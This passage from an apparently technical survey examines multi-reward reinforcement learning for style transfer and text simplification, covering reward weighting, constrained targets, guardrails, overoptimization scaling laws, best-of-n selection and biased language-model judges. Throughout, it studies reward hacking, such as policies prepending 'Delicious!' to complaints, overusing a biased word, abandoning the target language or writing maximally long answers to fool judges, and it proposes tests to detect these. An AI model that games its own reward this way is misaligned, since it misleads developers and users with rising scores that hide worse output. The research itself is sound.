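2. Raise the power for content as far as possible while content still has more reversals than style.
3. Raise the power for fluency as far as possible while fluency still has more reversals than both.

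An upper limit keeps any power from becoming extreme. The procedure adapts to the data, but it still prioritises style first, content second and fluency last. The results on the collection of 11 styles fit that order. Liu and May's system scored higher than STEER on style (0.746 against 0.654) and content (0.801 against 0.672) but lower on fluency (0.801 against 0.905). We can't tell from this comparison how much the changing powers contributed, because the two systems differ in other ways too and the scores come from the same models that supplied the reward.

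de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, set the weights from the style classifiers themselves. Their task was to generate text with several styles at once, such as negative but not toxic. They weighted each style's reward by the size of its classifier's gradient, a measure of how sharply the result responds to small changes. This gave better control over style than fixed weights did, without reducing the quality of the language. A classifier that is almost certain usually has a small gradient, so a style that the text already has should lose weight, whereas separate normalisation would keep it at full strength. But a classifier can also be certain and wrong, as it is about "Delicious! The food is disgusting".

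Another approach is to change the weights on a schedule. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* normalises each reward separately, then gradually increases the weight of one of them during training. This is simple, but someone has to decide in advance which reward should matter more later.

### Capping each score where it stops being useful

Balanced weights don't tell training when to stop raising a score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, give each reward a target, the value beyond which further increases go with worse text. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of a conversation, using two rewards. METEOR measures how well the words match those of a reference reply, and an intent classifier checks whether the line has the same purpose as the reference, such as asking a question.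 The method has four steps:

1. Train on each reward alone, without a KL penalty, and regularly record both rewards and a separate measure of quality.
2. Fit a surface that predicts quality from the two rewards together. Its highest point gives the pair of targets.
3. Train a new policy to stay as close as possible to the starting model while both rewards reach their targets.
4. Adjust the weights throughout training, raising a reward's weight when it is below its target and lowering it when it is above.

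The last two steps use a Lagrangian, the standard tool for optimising under constraints:

$$L = v_0 + \sum_i \xi_i\,(v_i - \theta_i)$$

Here $v_0$ measures closeness to the starting model, $v_i$ is the policy's average on reward $i$, $\theta_i$ is the target and $\xi_i$ is the weight. Training updates the policy to increase $L$ and the weights to decrease it. If a reward is below its target, the bracket is negative, so the weight rises to decrease $L$. If the reward overshoots, the weight falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

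The targets for the two rewards have to be set jointly because the rewards are correlated, so training on one also changes the other. The best pair of targets differed from the two values Moskovitz and colleagues found by studying each reward alone, and it gave better results.

This method outperformed a fixed weighted sum with a KL penalty, even though the researchers chose the fixed weights from ten preliminary runs, as many as they used to find the targets. It also stayed more stable when they trained three times as long. A version that treated the targets as minimums did nearly as well, but its intent score kept rising past the target. Maximising the rewards with the targets as upper limits worked less well, probably because the weights swung back and forth.

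The targets need to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10% too low sped up early progress but lowered the final quality. Setting them 10% too high made the policy drift from the starting model and push both rewards past the point where they were useful. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the targets during a single run of double length. This saved most of the computation, but the search still needs a trusted measure of quality during training.

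They measured quality by averaging word-overlap and diversity statistics, which they chose because these fell when either reward rose too far. They did not intend the statistics to represent human preferences, so the experiment shows that the method can stay within a known limit, but not that readers liked the text. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the same method to a learned reward model and likewise needs a second, trusted model to find the target.

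For sentiment transfer on Yelp, the target could be the 74.0% accuracy that human rewrites reach with Luo and colleagues' classifier. But the constraint applies to average accuracy, so a policy could reach 74% by putting "Delicious!" in front of three-quarters of the complaints and leaving the rest unchanged. Training might even be more likely to produce this solution, because such small edits could keep the policy close to a starting model that tends to copy its input.

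### Limits on individual outputs

Laban and colleagues, who train a model to simplify news articles, build upper limits into the scores for each output. The score for simpler vocabulary compares how common the added and deleted words are, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8. If $\Delta Z$ is the difference between the two averages, the score is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|\Delta Z - 0.4|}{0.4}\right)$$

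The word-choice score peaks at a word-frequency difference of 0.4, the median for simplifications written by people, and falls to zero at 0 and 0.8, so using ever more common words eventually lowers the score. The sentence-structure score has a similar target, which depends on the source. A paragraph at a tenth-grade reading level should drop by 3.1 grades, and one at a fourteenth-grade level by 5.6. The language-model part of the fluency score stops rising once the output is as probable as the original, so making the text blander and more predictable than that adds no reward.

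These limits can be too tight for small edits. Laban and colleagues give "vigorous" a frequency of 3.54 and "strong" 5.23. If a rewrite changed nothing in a paragraph except "vigorous" to "strong", the difference would be 1.69 and the vocabulary score would be zero. The whole reward would also be zero, because the scores are multiplied together.

Laban and colleagues also use guardrails, which are all-or-nothing checks on length and new names. They chose the length limits so that 98% of human simplifications would pass. A policy can still drift within those limits. The trained model's outputs averaged 85% of the length of their sources, compared with 92% for the human versions, and kept less of the content. The name check also rejects some good edits, such as replacing "La Paz" with "Bolivia".

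Guardrails catch only the faults that someone anticipated. When Laban and colleagues removed the fluency score, the model broke its text into fragments such as "To mark. The space agency has." Guardrails on length and new names would miss this fault, because the text is about the right length and contains no new names. Even the full system made mistakes that no guardrail covered, such as changing "virtually" to "mostly" in a sentence reporting that, of 70 planned summer camps, "54 were held virtually". People using the system's texts still finished a comprehension task 18% faster than people reading the originals, partly because the texts were shorter.

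A minimum score on one reward can also determine when another reward counts. In the mathematics experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues changed the length reward so that only correct answers could earn it. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were too long. Lowering the weight on length now steadily loosened the limit, which it had not done before the change.

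Style transfer could use the same rule, rewarding style only when the content score is above a minimum. "The movie is great" would then get no reward for being positive. An unchanged copy would pass the minimum but get little reward for style. "Delicious! The food is disgusting" would also pass, so it would still get the full style reward.

Ichihara and colleagues' English-to-Chinese translation experiments allow a direct comparison between a guardrail and separate normalisation. Llama had again learned to avoid writing in the target language, Chinese, this time to raise its score from a different readability model. As the guardrail, the researchers added a large penalty for any output that a language-detection program did not recognise as Chinese.

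| Training | Not in Chinese | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | |
| GRPO | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| MO-GRPO | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO with penalty | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| MO-GRPO with penalty | 0.6% | 74.0% |

Each fix alone raised the win rate to about 72%, and using both added only two or three points. The penalty was so large that the readability reward varied even more than before and still dominated GRPO's training, but writing in Chinese was now the quickest way to raise that reward.

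## Checking whether higher scores mean better text

A rising reward shows that a policy is getting better at earning the reward. To check whether the text is also improving, researchers have to track a second measure that they trust more and keep out of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller models' scores (the proxy reward) and recorded the large model's scores (the gold reward).

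The proxy reward kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's average reward is zero, these formulas fit the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The left formula is for reinforcement learning, and the right one is for best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ outputs for each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In both, $\alpha$ reflects the early improvement and $\beta$ the effect that later reverses it, but their values differ between the methods.

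The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n. It falls back to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning and twice that distance for best-of-n. Beyond that point, the optimised model is worse than the one it started from. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

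Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold reward. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward does, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A fall requires another kind of error, such as especially high proxy scores for a group of bad outputs.

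In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty acted much like ending training early. It made the policy stop moving away from its starting point sooner, but did not raise the gold reward the policy could reach at a given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study how the peak gold reward depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. As they varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the peak closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, although $\log M$ fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy. Both grow very slowly, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over that range. In their theory, ten times as much data adds at most about 2.3 to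 the KL divergence over which optimisation still helps.

The theory assumes that the comparisons reflect true quality apart from random noise, which is false when the data are biased. For example, a style classifier trained on ten times as many Amazon reviews would learn the link between "game" and bad reviews even more reliably.

The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the trusted measure and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

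*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem in best-of-n to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As $n$ grows, quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when each pattern occurs on problems with right and wrong answers. With few samples, it matters whether a correct answer usually outscores a wrong one. With many, the highest-scoring correct answer competes with the highest-scoring wrong one, so the extremes decide. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers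 have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls, and the wrong answers catch up after roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

When the means differ by 1, $n^\star$ is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3 and about 7 if they differ by 0.5. A reward for rewriting would behave this way if most bad rewrites scored poorly but a few, such as "Delicious! The food is disgusting", scored higher than every good one.

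Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that quality has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, whatever the true reward. This is too general. Suppose the only good outputs are those in the top 10% by proxy score, excluding those between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. Best-of-20 then returns a good output 70% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time and best-of-100,000 almost always. The theorem does hold if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. This is often plausible, and would mean that once a trusted measure starts to fall, drawing more samples won't help.

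### Best-of-32 in the RLPrompt comparison

Best-of-n changes no parameters, so it is easy to overlook as a form of optimisation. The KL divergence it produces is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 2.5 for 32 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Choosing among 32 samples can make an output at most 32 times as likely as before, so it is unlikely to return text that the model almost never writes, but it easily finds tricks that the model uses occasionally. If a model puts "Delicious!" in front of an unchanged complaint 5% of the time, at least one of 32 samples will do so 81% of the time, and the system will return that sample if it has the highest reward.

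For every system in their Yelp comparison, Deng and colleagues generated 32 outputs and kept the one with the highest reward. One baseline gave GPT-2 the review in quotation marks with no instruction, and its selected outputs still scored 94.8 on style, compared with 94.2 for RLPrompt's trained prompts. Most of the baseline's score probably came from selection, because a model that is just continuing a quoted complaint is unlikely to turn it into praise. The trained prompts did raise the content score, from 37.4 to 72.1.

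RLPrompt's main competitor was DiRR, a system by Liu and colleagues that fine-tunes all of GPT-2. RLPrompt scored higher on both automatic joint scores, but human raters rated DiRR higher.

| Measure | RLPrompt, automatic | DiRR, automatic | RLPrompt, human (1–5) | DiRR, human (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 72.1 | 78.8 | 4.41 | 4.83 |
| Style | 94.2 | 97.7 | 4.68 | 4.69 |
| Fluency | 89.5 | 75.6 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
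| GM | 84.7 | 83.5 | 4.63 | 4.72 |
| J | 61.4 | 59.6 | not reported | not reported |

The automatic scores and the human ratings rank the systems in the same order on each quality, but the sizes of the differences don't match. The grammaticality classifier's fluency scores for the systems were 14 points apart, while people rated them only 0.16 apart on a five-point scale. The reversal therefore comes from how the fluency classifier's scale affects the joint score, and is not evidence that RLPrompt gamed its reward.

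Both rankings are uncertain. RLPrompt led by 1.8 in J, but its J had a standard deviation of 2.2 across three sets of prompts. The human evaluation covered 100 outputs per system, with three ratings per output and only fair agreement between raters (a kappa of 0.35, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If ratings of individual outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.8, the standard error of a difference between two systems is about 0.11. The 0.09 difference in human GM could therefore easily be due to chance, though the 0.42 difference in content probably isn't.

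Other measures support DiRR's lead on content. Deng and colleagues used the same content measure for the reward and the evaluation, but they also compared outputs with human rewrites that played no part in training or selection. DiRR scored higher than RLPrompt on both BLEU (30.0 against 24.2) and BERTScore (61.7 against 59.0). RLPrompt's apparent advantage over handwritten prompts also depends on the choice of baseline. A handwritten prompt from earlier work reached a J of 62.3, slightly above RLPrompt's average, but the main results average it with two weaker prompts written for the experiment.

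Comparisons this close are common, and researchers rarely test them statistically. Ostheimer and colleagues reviewed 89 papers on style transfer and found that 68 included human evaluation, but only two of those 68 included a statistical analysis. Only five of the 89 reported more than one training run. Ostheimer and colleagues recommend a power analysis, which estimates beforehand how many ratings a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

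### A larger disagreement on Amazon

Liu and colleagues' results on Amazon are stronger evidence that a higher score does not necessarily mean better text. Three people rated the style of each of 100 outputs per system from 1 to 3.

| System | Automatic style accuracy | Human style rating |
|---|---|---|
| Tag&Gen | 79.9 | 1.98 |
| DiRR | 62.2 | 2.09 |
| B-GST | 60.3 | 2.04 |

Tag&Gen has by far the highest accuracy but the lowest human rating for style. Liu and colleagues report statistical significance only for the average over style, content and fluency, so the 0.11 difference in style may be due to chance. But even a tie would cast doubt on the classifier. If people gave every successful rewrite a 3 and every failure a 1, a real lead of 17.7 points in accuracy would raise Tag&Gen's average style rating by 0.35.

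Overuse of "game" probably explains only a small part of that lead. Tag&Gen used the word 43 more times than DiRR across 1,000 test outputs, which adds about four points of accuracy. Other product words may also have raised its accuracy. On Yelp, which has no such obvious bias, DiRR's accuracy was eight points higher than B-GST's, but people gave both systems 2.42 for style.

### Tests for a trained policy

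| Test | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A held-out metric with different training data | Flaws specific to the reward | Flaws that both measures share |
| Deleting a suspected trigger | A style score that depends on one word | Tricks that nobody suspects |
| Comparing word counts in outputs and sources | A word that the policy overuses | Errors that differ from sentence to sentence |
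| Copying and random-retrieval baselines | A metric that gives credit for doing nothing useful | Faults in a particular system |
| Human ratings of whole outputs | Anything a reader notices | Small differences, and styles that raters can't recognise |

A held-out metric is most useful when researchers record it throughout training, because the warning sign is a reward that keeps rising after the metric has levelled off. It is reasonable to choose the best checkpoint using that metric, but doing so makes the chosen checkpoint's score somewhat too high, so the final evaluation needs another measure. Different training data matters more than a different architecture, since BERT and fastText shared the Amazon bias.

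Deletion tests need a comparison because deleting a word can lower the style score of a good rewrite too. Removing "delicious" from "The food is delicious" would do this. Deleting the first word of each output worked as a test on Yelp because it lowered the gaming model's style score far more than the repaired model's. Human rewrites would be an even better comparison where they exist.

Ranking words by how much more often they appear in the outputs than in the sources can reveal a trick that nobody has thought of. Some increases are legitimate, since positive rewrites should contain more praise, so the ranking should also include counts from human rewrites or real sentences in the target style for comparison. On Amazon, "game" would have been near the top of this ranking. The method works less well when the tricks are spread over many words.

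The two baselines, unchanged copies and random sentences in the target style, test the metrics more than the policy. If either scores close to a real system, the metric can't support claims about that system. A study that uses best-of-n also needs a baseline that applies the same selection to an untrained model, as in Deng and colleagues' test without instructions. Reporting each system's scores without selection would show how much the sampling contributes.

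Human raters need to see the source as well as the rewrite, or a fluent sentence that changes the meaning will look fine. They also need to be able to recognise the style. Liu and colleagues left style out of their human evaluation of formality because raters found it hard to tell formal from informal sentences. Raters can also miss subtle errors, and *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites evidence that reinforcement learning can produce mistakes that are increasingly hard for people to detect.

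### How well language-model judges agree with people

Language models are the obvious substitute when human ratings are too expensive. Their style ratings correlate better with people's than classifier scores do. In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests on removing toxic language from English text, GPT-4's style ratings correlated at 0.74 with people's, compared with 0.36 for a classifier. GPT-4 also judged fluency fairly well on sentiment transfer, where perplexity from GPT-2 was a poor guide. It was weakest at judging content on that task.

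Agreement between a judge and people looks higher when researchers average scores before comparing them. *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 on style, based on average scores for five models and four styles. Averaging removes much of the judge's random error, which is fine when the goal is to rank systems. But a reward has to rank individual outputs, and best-of-n favours those the judge overrates.

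Agreement can also vary by language. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) compares a judge's style ratings with people's in eight languages. In one set of results, the correlations are between 0.33 and 0.51 for seven languages and about zero for Czech. The correlations in a second set are higher, from 0.62 to 0.99, probably because it compares averages for whole systems.

Gehrmann tested how well automatic judges can tell whether a summary's claims are supported by its source article, a question close to content preservation. The best language model's scores correlated with human judgements at 0.50, compared with 0.59 for a smaller metric trained for the task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed on only 73%. The two models probably rely on similar features of the text, so using one to check the other gives less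 protection than you would expect from models built by different developers.

### What happens when a policy trains against a judge

Gehrmann lists several known biases of language-model judges and reward models, which tend to favour long answers and confident wording, give style more weight than content, and change their preference with the order in which two outputs appear. The bias towards style is a particular risk in text rewriting, because a judge may miss lost content when a rewrite has the target style. More detailed instructions seem to help little, which suggests that judges rely mostly on criteria learned in training.

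A policy can benefit from a judge's biases even if it wasn't trained on that judge's scores. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, GPT-4 also rated the Qwen2.5 models' answers on the same 1-to-5 scale as the human raters.

| Training reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 |
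| General reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 |

GPT-4 gave its highest rating to the model that people liked least. Training with the general reward model had led that model to write answers of the maximum length, and GPT-4 probably favoured long answers too, even though its instructions listed conciseness as a criterion. Nobody had trained on GPT-4's ratings, so they were technically a held-out metric, but they probably had the same flaw as the reward. GPT-4 also rated ROUGE-L as harmful, although people slightly preferred the result.

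Judges newer than GPT-4 may be better at ignoring length, but outputs also got longer when *RLAR* used GPT-5 as the training reward. In rewriting, a good output is usually about as long as its source, so a simple length limit would remove much of the advantage of longer outputs. It would not correct a judge's preference for confident or stylish wording.

One possible defence is to trust a score less when the output is unfamiliar. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n selection on school mathematics problems by subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each score. Accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew, whereas with ordinary best-of-n selection it rose and then fell. The method should help more against strange outputs than against long, ordinary-looking answers.

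### Metrics and reward models as separate fields

Evaluation metrics and reward models both score the quality of a text, but the researchers who build them seldom cite each other's work. Gehrmann analysed the citations of up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other. In papers on reward models, almost 40% of citations went to other work on reward models.

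A paper introducing a benchmark for reward models concluded that judging difficult pairs of translations would require more sophisticated methods, but it had not tested any translation metric. Gehrmann ran CometKiwi, a 2022 metric with 550 million parameters, on the same pairs. For translations from English into Chinese, it picked the better one 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% against GPT-4o's 77% when the source was Chinese, so neither is the best choice for every task.

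Gehrmann wants the two fields to share methods and test data but not to merge, because a measure that becomes a training target stops being a reliable check. In style transfer, a metric that agrees well with human ratings of existing systems may be a good candidate for a reward, but the evaluation then needs a different measure. Before relying on a language-model judge for the evaluation, researchers can have people rate a sample of outputs from before and after training and see whether the judge's average moves in the same direction as the human average. For the policy trained on the general reward model, GPT-4's average rose by 0.40 while the human average fell by 0.66.
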